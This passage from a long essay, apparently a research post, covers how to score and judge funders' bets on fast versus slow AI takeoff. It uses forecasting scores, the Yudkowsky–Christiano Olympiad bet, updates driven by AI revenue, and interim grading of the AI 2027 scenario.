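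Statisticians measure this loss of information with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would tell us as much about the average success rate. If *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with one another, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten projects with a correlation of 1 count as a single trial. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.8 trials, and with 0.1 they count as only 5.3.

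The ten projects may still provide several trials of *q*, the chance that the work succeeds in its decisive scenario. Each team's work gets a real test if takeoff is fast. Even if it is slow, reviewers can at least check whether each team produced the theory or tools it promised.

Agreement among funders can be misleading for the same reason. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom agree and one of whom makes a very different forecast. The nineteen may rely on the same information or share a bias, while the twentieth may know something useful. If ten funders back fast takeoff after reading the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

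### Scoring probabilities

Counting successes and failures also ignores how confident people were. Someone who gave a failed project a 20% chance of success made a smaller mistake than someone who gave it 90%. A *proper scoring rule* grades the probabilities people gave, in a way that gives them the best expected score for reporting what they really believe.

The *Brier score*, in the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein use, is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.5. Many people leave out the doubling, which makes the worst score 1. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get more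 negative scores.

Here are both scores for the funder of project A, who gave fast takeoff a 20% chance, and for the critic who gave it 5%.

| | Brier, if slow | Brier, if fast | Logarithmic, if slow | Logarithmic, if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder (20%) | 0.08 | 1.28 | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| Critic (5%) | 0.005 | 1.805 | −0.07 | −4.32 |

The gap between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If takeoff is fast, the funder would score 2 bits higher than the critic, a ratio of 4. If it is slow, the critic would score a quarter of a bit higher, a ratio of only 1.19, which is weak evidence that the critic is the better forecaster.

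The funder can't improve their expected score by misreporting. A funder who believes the probability is 20% has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.32 for reporting 20%, 0.34 for reporting 30%, and 0.365 for copying the critic's forecast.

The choice of score matters a great deal for very improbable scenarios. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 1.96 and 2.00. Their logarithmic scores are −6.6 and −13.3, a gap that reflects the hundredfold difference between their forecasts. The logarithmic score therefore seems better for research bets, although anyone who said 0% would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

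A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is hard to check with a handful of forecasts. If someone gives 20% to each of five independent events, the chance that none of them happens is 33% if every forecast is exactly right, and 77% if the true chance of each event is only 5%. Estimating a success rate near 20% with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 64 independent forecasts at that level alone. A few forecasts can reveal only gross errors. For example, if three independent events that someone called 99% certain all fail to happen, that person was almost certainly overconfident.

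Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge either. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, note that forecasters can always make their calibration error as small as they like, and they recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and refinement, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and 20 succeed. A reviewer who gave every grant a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.32. Another reviewer gave 50% to 30 of the grants, of which 15 succeeded, and about 7% to the other 70, of which 5 succeeded. This reviewer was just as well calibrated but gets a lower, better score of 0.24 for knowing which grants were more promising.

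Measuring skill takes a lot of questions. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament on geopolitical questions, identified its *superforecasters* as roughly the top 2% of participants over a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions. Few research funders will see 100 of their bets resolved in a career. In one analysis that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, forecasters' scores on one random half of their questions correlated at 0.75 with their scores on the other half, which suggests that they differed in real skill. But the correlation between people's ranks in one season and the next was only 0.37 in one comparison and 0.44 in another.

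### The Olympiad bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano are two of the best-known opponents in the debate about takeoff, and they have scored one prediction against each other. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff and Christiano a more gradual one. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems.

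Yudkowsky gave AI a chance of "at least 16%" of being able to win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano first said less than 4%, as he later explained in a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He then published the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold under exam conditions in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

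In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), earning 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the IMO had certified Google's result, while OpenAI had not entered and had tested its own model under the contest's rules. Google DeepMind (2025) said its system had kept to the 4.5-hour time limit, whereas its systems the year before had needed two to three days. The Manifold question was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and it did so with Christiano's confirmation.

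Yudkowsky therefore won by a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have won by a ratio of 0.92/0.84, or about an eighth of a bit. Neither forecast looks good by itself. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 1.41 and Christiano's was 1.69, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.5. A commenter under Christiano's post who said 30% also did better than both.

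Other forecasters also gave a gold medal a low probability, as Christiano did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold by 2025 and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the experts to the progress that AI made on three other benchmarks. These four results aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would probably have got all of them wrong.

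With a ratio of 2, an observer who had trusted both men equally would move to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky, which is probably too large a shift. Christiano at first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but he moved the remark to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither had put much effort into the question. Someone else in the discussion added that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

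Christiano had also written down what he would learn from losing. He would perhaps raise his probability of a "hard" (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. He expected to learn little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He also expected to learn little about extrapolating trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. By his own account, the result was evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it barely tested these two ideas, which are central to Christiano's case for gradual takeoff.

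How the AI systems won gold weakens the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems they solved were unusually easy for an Olympiad. A coach of the US team rated their difficulty between 5 and 25, and rated the sixth problem, which neither system solved, at 50. AI systems had already solved problems about as hard as those five. Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind somewhat less.

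His 4% forecast about the hardest problem did better, but only just. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems in July 2026, one Olympiad after the deadline. A forecast with a fixed date is easy to score, but it gets the same credit whether the event happens a year later or never. A judgment of how well Christiano understood the pace of AI progress should give some weight to how close he came to losing this one too.

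It is also unclear how well near-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. The long-term questions are still open, so the more accurate forecasters may yet prove better at judging those risks. An older study of political experts by Philip Tetlock, which Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, found a correlation of 0.53 between calibration on short-term and long-term questions, but political questions may be a poor guide to superhuman AI.

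### Signs of judgment that need no final result

With so few results to go on, reviewers have to look at how the bettor reasoned. Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of skill. For signs that did not rely on past accuracy, the median correlation was only 0.20. These figures also come mostly from people in forecasting tournaments and studies, who had no grant to win and so had less reason than grant applicants to fake signs of skill.

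A bet can't be scored without an explicit probability, so stating one is valuable. But a funder who already wants to back project A can work out that it needs a probability above 18% and write down 20%. It helps to check whether the funder wrote the number down before choosing, and whether they used the same number in other decisions. Exact figures can also seem better founded than they are, since 20% looks the same on paper whether it took months of modelling or five minutes. Bounds such as "at least 16%" cause a different problem, because a forecaster can claim extra credit for a success without risking more on a failure. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he had one, and later treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

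Considering alternatives seems to be weakly correlated with accuracy. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, forecasters who compared an event with similar past cases tended to be more accurate (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), as did those who weighed opposing arguments (0.20 and 0.28). Those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate. An applicant can easily add "on the other hand" to a proposal, and a long list of rejected options may contain none that anyone would have chosen. A comparison is more convincing if the rejected option could have won. The funder of project A could show that project B might have won by publishing the figures for B and the probability at which B becomes the better choice.

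A funder who names *conditions for stopping* in advance will find it harder to explain away bad news. For instance, the funder might promise to end project A if no other research group is using its methods within three years. Suppose a team that will eventually succeed has a 30% chance of missing this deadline, and a team that will fail has a 90% chance. Missing it then multiplies the odds of failure by three, which makes it a useful test. A funder can fake such a test by choosing a condition that will almost never apply, or one so vague ("if progress is disappointing") that nobody can say when it does. Asking the funder how likely the grant is to end early should expose the first trick. If the answer is 1% for a long shot, the condition tests very little. Stopping on schedule may have been part of a good plan, though people can misread it as an admission of error.

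People who respond to evidence should sometimes become more confident and sometimes less, so reviewers often look for updates in both directions. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on the size and frequency of updates than on their direction. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Update size was one of the best predictors of error, with a correlation of 0.49. In an experiment that researchers described in Scientific American, people randomly assigned to an hour of training made smaller, more frequent updates and more accurate forecasts. The training may have improved both their updating and their accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the updating made them more accurate. Anyone who knows that reviewers like small updates can also fake them, for example by moving a forecast from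 20% to 21% and back.

Repeated updates in the same direction are easy to mistake for bias. Suppose a funder gives a breakthrough a 20% chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance each year. If nothing has happened after five years, the chance for the remaining five is about 11%, and with one year left it is about 2%. The funder should lower the estimate every year unless other evidence arrives. A reasonable person's estimate would usually decline steadily, because the small yearly declines balance the less likely jump to 100%. Frequent reversals can also be a bad sign. One analysis of the Good Judgment Project found that most forecasters moved their estimates more than they should have, given where they started.

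*Subsidiary predictions* are about events that should come first if the decisive scenario is on its way. They are probably the hardest of these signs to fake, provided that an opponent agrees to the terms and gives a different probability. Suppose an event has a 60% chance if takeoff will be fast and 30% if it will be slow. The odds of a fast takeoff then double if the event happens and fall by about 43% if it doesn't. Without an opponent, a funder can pick events that everyone expects, such as higher benchmark scores next year, and collect successes that are no evidence for either side. Even an honest prediction may have little to do with the view it is meant to test, so it helps to write down beforehand what each result would and wouldn't show, as Christiano did.

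Good subsidiary predictions can be very hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano too could risk a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on such fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

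## Scoring a bet while its scenario is still open

A funder who must decide next month whether to renew project A can't wait until 2045 to learn who was right about takeoff. The funder can still make some judgments now, but they depend on why there is no result yet.

### Pending, ruled out or unobservable

A scenario is *pending* if it can still happen, and *ruled out* once something incompatible with it has happened. Christiano's question about the hardest Olympiad problem was pending until the July 2025 contest, the last before his deadline. Fast takeoff has no deadline, and only a takeoff too long to count as fast would rule it out. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, five years would be too long, but eighteen months falls between their "months" and their "years", so people could argue about it indefinitely. The longer we wait without a takeoff, the less probable a fast one becomes,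 but waiting doesn't rule it out.

A scenario can also be *unobservable*, meaning that nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, as when AI kills everyone. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance in each of three decades, and a rival gives it 1%. The rival has the better score in every future where someone is left to check. But this is only weak evidence for the rival's forecast, because the likelihood ratio in its favour after three decades is (0.99/0.90)³, or about 1.33.

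It seems safe to treat thirty years of survival as weak evidence for the rival, even though nobody could have observed anything else. In the philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad, a prisoner whose fifty executioners all miss could not have observed their own death, but still has good reason to think that the executioners meant to miss. Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes.

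The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet on human extinction by paying first. In 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still alive in 2030. This arrangement settles who gets the money, but if the doomsday forecast comes true, nobody will be left to check it.

### Why a wager can be called off and a grant can't

Suppose the funder and the critic make a *conditional wager* on whether project A's methods will work if takeoff is fast. If takeoff is slow, both take back their stakes. That is fair because they disagreed only about *q*, the work's chance of success, which a slow takeoff doesn't test.

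The researchers spend the money and the years whether takeoff is fast or slow, and if it is slow, choosing A over B means 0.2 points less risk reduction. By-products, such as a trained team that can move to other problems, may offset some of that loss. To justify the grant, the funder therefore needed a reasonable *p* as well as a reasonable *q*. People who defend a failed bet by pointing out that its conditions never came about may be defending their opinion of the research well, but they still have to explain why they thought those conditions were likely enough to justify funding it.

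### How much to learn from nothing happening

While a scenario is pending, each year without it is usually some evidence against it. How much depends on when the forecaster expected it. Let *p* be the original probability of the scenario and *m* the share of that probability that lay before now. If the scenario is going to happen, there was a chance of 1 − *m* that it would not have happened yet. If it is never going to happen, its absence so far was certain. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

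*P* = *p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *p*)

This amounts to multiplying the odds by 1 − *m*. If half of the probability has gone, for instance, 20% becomes 11%.

Project A needed its scenario to have a probability above 18% to be a better choice than Project B. A funder who starts at 20% will drop below that once the dates that held a ninth of their probability have passed without the scenario happening, and B is then the better choice for a new grant. For a funder who starts at one in three, dates holding more than half of the probability can pass before B becomes the better choice.

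Two people with the same *p* can have very different values of *m*. Suppose both give an event a 20% chance of happening within twenty years, but one spreads the probability evenly and the other puts nearly all of it in the last five years. If the event hasn't happened after ten years, the first person's estimate should fall to 11%, while the second's should barely change. *m* should come from the original forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster who always expects the event in about ten years can claim every year that almost none of the probability has passed.

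The formula also assumes that the event could not have happened yet if the rival view were true. That is often wrong for takeoff, because the rival to a fast takeoff is a slow one, which would also have had some chance, *n*, of beginning by now. The last term then becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*). When *n* equals *m*, the probability of a fast takeoff doesn't change, so elapsed time is evidence about when takeoff will begin but not about its speed.

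### Christiano's revenue calculation

In 2023 Christiano applied the same reasoning to money instead of years. He describes a slow takeoff as one in which general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. In a fast takeoff they earn less before that point, but it isn't clear how much less. Christiano guessed somewhere between $10 million a year, roughly what ten people in a basement might make, and $10 trillion, just below the slow-takeoff figure.

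That range covers six tenfold steps, and Christiano assigned a sixth of the probability to each. On the slow view, revenue was always going to pass through every level. On the fast view, each step that passes without a takeoff rules out another sixth of the probability. The table applies this to a funder who began at 20% and to someone who began at one in three, assuming both chose their figures before AI revenue reached $10 million.

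| AI revenue per year, with no fast takeoff so far | Share of probability gone (*m*) | Shift in odds towards slow | 20% becomes | One in three becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1/6 | 1.2 | 17% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 14% | 25% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 11% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 8% | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 4% | 8% |

Christiano put AI revenue at about $1 billion for 2023. It passed $100 billion in 2026. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion by August. These figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's securities filing later put its own run rate at $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in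 *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method. When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full payment, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

The two companies' total is therefore about $131 billion or $151 billion, and the shift in odds is 3.2 or 3.3. Christiano had warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions and suggested that cost might be a better measure, but the difference hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. Run rates can also overstate a growing company's revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported actual revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, or $68 billion a year. With that figure, the shift is still above 3. Including other AI companies' sales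 would increase the shift, but even a total of $300 billion gives only about 4.

The date someone chose their probability matters more. A funder who settled on 20% in 2023 already knew that AI was earning about $1 billion without a takeoff, and shouldn't count that evidence again. Only the steps since then are new, and they lower the odds by a factor of a bit over 2, which brings the 20% down to about 10%, not 7%.

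The main objection is that nobody who expected a fast takeoff had agreed to this distribution. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who leaned towards fast takeoff, told Christiano that his own view made no prediction about how much money existing kinds of AI would earn, because he didn't think they were early versions of the AI that would take off. He argued that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium either, and that it would be wrong to make up a prediction for the law and then mark it down. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year. On that view, passing the first few steps was no evidence because they were never in doubt.

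Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed has to include some prediction of this type, because if ordinary AI transforms the world first, that is a slow takeoff. Byrnes could put all of the improbability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Then nothing so far should change his mind, but he would need a reason why $1 trillion is possible and $10 trillion isn't. Christiano conceded that the upper limit could be $100 trillion, to be generous, which would reduce today's shift from just over 3 to about 2.4.

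Both seem partly right. The threefold shift is a fair estimate for an observer who has no idea where a fast takeoff would interrupt revenue growth. It can't show that Byrnes was wrong, because he never held the distribution that produces it. But when people decline to give any distribution, no one can learn whether they were wrong until the outcome is known, and a funder can reasonably give their view less weight for that reason.

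The calculation is also one-sided, since rising revenue can only lower the probability of a fast takeoff. Christiano accepted this. If Alice expects the world to end at a fixed date and Bob thinks it could end at any time before then, Bob's view must become less likely every day the world survives, and it becomes more likely only if the world ends before Alice's date.

### Whether to start and whether to continue

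Suppose the estimated probability of fast takeoff has fallen from 20% to 11% since the grant to A. If 20% was a reasonable estimate at the time, starting A was right. That doesn't settle whether the funder should keep funding A.

Suppose A needs two equal payments, is worth nothing half-finished, and has already received one. The second payment would buy A's whole benefit of 1 point if takeoff is fast, which is worth 0.11 points at the new probability of 11%. The same payment would buy half of B's benefit, or about 0.09 points, so the funder should finish A. At the same probability, a funder who hadn't yet paid for any of A would need to make both payments to get 0.11 points from it, and would get 0.19 points by spending that money on B, so that funder should choose B.

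The work already done on A is a reason to finish it, because it makes the rest of A cheap, but the money already spent is not. In this example the threshold for continuing is 9.5%, about half the threshold for starting. So a funder's unwillingness to make the same grant today is not a reason to cancel it.

The decisions to start A and to continue it can deserve different judgments for other reasons too. A funder might have started A on a careless estimate and still be right to finish it. Or the original estimate may have been excellent, but the team may have since shown that it can't do the work. Deciding whether to continue requires new estimates of *p*, *q*, *d* and the remaining cost, while the decision to start should be judged on the original estimates.

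### When "not yet" is an excuse

Philip Tetlock asked some of the political experts in his study to look back on forecasts that had failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described seven *belief-system defences*, or ways they protected their beliefs. Each has a counterpart in arguments about takeoff.

| Tetlock's defence | What a backer of fast takeoff might say | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
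| The conditions were not met | Governments slowed AI down | The forecast named the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | A war cut off the supply of chips | The shock would have stopped a real takeoff |
| It almost happened | One laboratory came very close | Independent evidence shows how close |
| Only the timing was wrong | It will happen in the 2030s | The original forecast allowed for that date |
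| The subject is too unpredictable | Nobody can forecast AI | The forecaster was equally modest before |
| It was the right mistake to make | Missing a fast takeoff would have been worse | The funder had compared the costs beforehand |
| Unlikely things happen | We only said 20% | They did say 20% |

Experts who had been wrong used these defences much more than those who had been right, and those who relied on them changed their minds less. Few of the successful forecasters volunteered that they had almost been wrong. Tetlock accepted that a defence could be correct in a given case. Some of these defences resemble the argument for project A, which was a long shot from the start. Such a defence is respectable if the funder wrote that argument down at the time, but much less so if they thought of it after takeoff turned out slow.

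A single excuse is hard to judge, so it helps to look at several in a row. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to do this around 1970. He argued that scientists work within *research programmes*, each with a hard core of ideas that its followers won't give up and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Adjusting the belt is normal. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed, but never found it. A programme is *progressive* if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if the adjustments only explain away failures.

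For a bet on fast takeoff, the hard core might be that AI able to improve itself will leave people very little time to react. The date, the type of AI and the amount of money it earns beforehand belong to the belt. Moving the date by ten years is a neutral change. If backers also correctly predict what will happen in the meantime, their programme is progressing. Christiano complained in 2023 that the fast view amounted in practice to "anything goes" until just before the end. If so, its backers can neither pass nor fail a test for a long time.

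Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that the standard has no force without a time limit. A programme that is degenerating today may recover, as atomism did after long periods of disrepute. If people may wait for a recovery, it is hard to say why they should not wait a little longer, and any fixed limit might make them abandon a good idea just before it succeeds. Lakatos more or less accepted this. He thought it could be rational to stay with a degenerating programme as long as one admitted its poor record, but that journals could also refuse to publish its papers and foundations to fund it.

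That division suits research bets quite well. Feyerabend's objection is strong against anyone who declares agent foundations or the fast takeoff view dead, but weaker against a funder, who only needs to know whether the chance of recovery is worth more than the next best use of the money, not whether the programme will recover. That comparison can supply the missing limit, which in the example above was 18% for a new project and 9.5% for a half-finished one.

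### Substitutes for a final result

A reviewer who can't wait for the outcome can score old forecasts against what a well-informed crowd believes now. Suppose the crowd currently gives fast takeoff a 10% chance. If we take that as the true probability, the funder's forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.20, and the critic's forecast of 5% has a slightly better score of 0.185. If the crowd moves to 15%, the scores become 0.26 and 0.275, and the funder's is better.

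This method rewards agreement with the crowd, which may be wrong. Before the Olympiad bet was settled, a reviewer could have scored it using the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Christiano's forecast was closer than Yudkowsky's to the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts, so he would have scored better, although he later lost the bet. The crowd may also have formed its opinion by reading the people it is supposed to grade.

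Forecasts about AI risk can also change the outcome they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that causes a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. In the paper's simplified version, the government acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, and no forecast can be correct. A warning of fast takeoff might similarly persuade governments to slow AI down, and would then look mistaken because they had acted on it.

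Boeken and colleagues' remedy is a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each possible response. "Many cases without distancing, few with it" can be correct whatever the government does, provided that the forecast affects cases only through the government's choice. But only the half about the response the government chooses is tested. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the responses that might occur, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about those that won't. Someone who says that AI would have taken over if nobody had worked on safety is making a counterfactual claim.

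Scoring only the half that occurs also gives forecasters an incentive to lie. Suppose a forecaster believes that research programme X has a 50% chance of success and Y has 10%, and that the funder will back whichever gets the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these beliefs honestly, the funder will choose X, and the expected Brier score will be 0.50. If the forecaster instead reports 5% for X, the funder will choose Y, so nobody will try X and discover the lie, and the expected score will improve to 0.18.

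Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general when forecasts have this influence. One of their solutions, which applies to some kinds of decision, is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the person who uses the forecast. The forecaster above would then lose by steering the funder away from X. This could work for ordinary grants, but it is less promising for forecasts of takeoff, where the reward might come decades later or not at all.

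In a simulation, researchers can see what happens both with and without a given change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete. Forecasters get a report on the game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on from there. They can then score forecasts of both outcomes.

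Lee and colleagues gave 4,655 yes-or-no questions to 30 language models. Models that did well on them also tended to do well on a benchmark of real-world questions (rank correlation 0.43). For a group of nine models, average Brier scores were about 29% worse for events 210 turns ahead than for events 30 turns ahead. Simulation also provides many examples of disasters that are rare in the real world. In one analysis, the model gave a civilisation's treasury only a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but at the longest horizons this happened about half the time.

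The tests with altered games are only demonstrations so far, and they cover just two kinds of change. Freeciv also has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill at forecasting it may not carry over to a world of adaptive opponents. A simulated takeoff would be harder to trust, because its designers would have to decide how quickly AI can improve itself, which is the question in dispute. Such a test might still show who reasons well about interventions, which would be some evidence about *q* and *d*.

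### Grading *AI 2027*

The most thorough attempt to grade an open takeoff forecast is of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project. It describes month by month how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and reach *superintelligence*, far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, about a year later. The scenario contains many numerical predictions, and its authors have graded it themselves.

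What counts as a good score for AI 2027 depends on what it claimed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and expected many of the details to be wrong. The scenario's year, 2027, was the one lead author Daniel Kokotajlo thought most likely, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had already moved to 2028 by publication. If the scenario's takeoff falls in mid-2027 and his median was mid-2028, progress at roughly 70% of the scenario's pace would have matched his median forecast.

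The grading method has four steps, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets out:

1. Write a detailed account of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it or going somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the account.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

This produces a score long before the scenario ends, but the score depends heavily on the third step. Once a grader decides that the world is on the predicted path, they treat every shortfall as a delay and none as evidence against the path. This is Tetlock's timing defence in numerical form. The defence may well be correct here, but we can't tell that from the percentage.

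*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the AI 2027 forecasting model, or 0.66 times the pace shown by the published curve, which contained an error.

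The overall figure also depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged. Combining categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they preferred the lower figures and explained why, but a less careful grader could have chosen whichever figure suited them.

By July, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the disappointing SWE-bench result, and about late-2025 computing power. They had also split one measure of how much AI speeds up research into two. These changes are sensible, since a prediction for mid-2025 is not much use for measuring the pace in mid-2026. But some of the rise may come from the changes,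 and a reader can't tell how much without seeing the old measures continued. The update also reported clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but they saw little sign of that.

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they judged to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, Kokotajlo's from August, had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

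The earlier 75% and the November figure of more than 100% are not on the same scale. The earlier grades averaged many measures of the industry, most of them public. The November figure is an estimate of one quantity at one company, and METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that, its contribution is about 1.2 times. That would probably put Anthropic behind the scenario, where AI already speeds up software progress by 1.5 times in early 2026.

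The closest thing to a common measure is AI's effect on the speed of AI research, and estimates of it changed a great deal. In August it was well behind the other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the scenario began. Three months later it was the reason for judging reality to be ahead of the scenario. Either AI research sped up remarkably during the autumn or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

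If the November estimate is right, the authors' August model gave less than 4% to something that happened. That earns a poor logarithmic score, below −4.6 bits, and a rival who had given it 20% would lead by a likelihood ratio of more than 5. The authors looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. The error makes it harder to credit them with foresight, because they produced both the scenario that now looked slow and the model that had made the November estimate look very unlikely. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, all the authors thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. A reviewer who had marked them down in February for predicting too much would have had to reverse that criticism in November.

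Other measures used that same month led to different conclusions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that its estimate of the length of real research tasks AI could reliably complete was more than 100 times too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that AI research was speeding up but argued that this is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with longer timelines dispute that such automation leads quickly to superintelligence, and the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't test that claim. A funder who wants to use interim marks to decide on project A's renewal would do well to choose the measures and their weights when making the grant, and to specify then which measures are evidence about the speed of takeoff and which are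 evidence only about its date.

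## Whether bets on fast takeoff can yet be called wrong

By December 2026, AI was doing part of the work of building its own successors, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning well over $100 billion a year, and no takeoff had happened. Both sides of the takeoff debate count this as evidence for their view, partly because "fast takeoff" has referred to several different predictions, some of which have held up much worse than others.

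### Three meanings of "fast"

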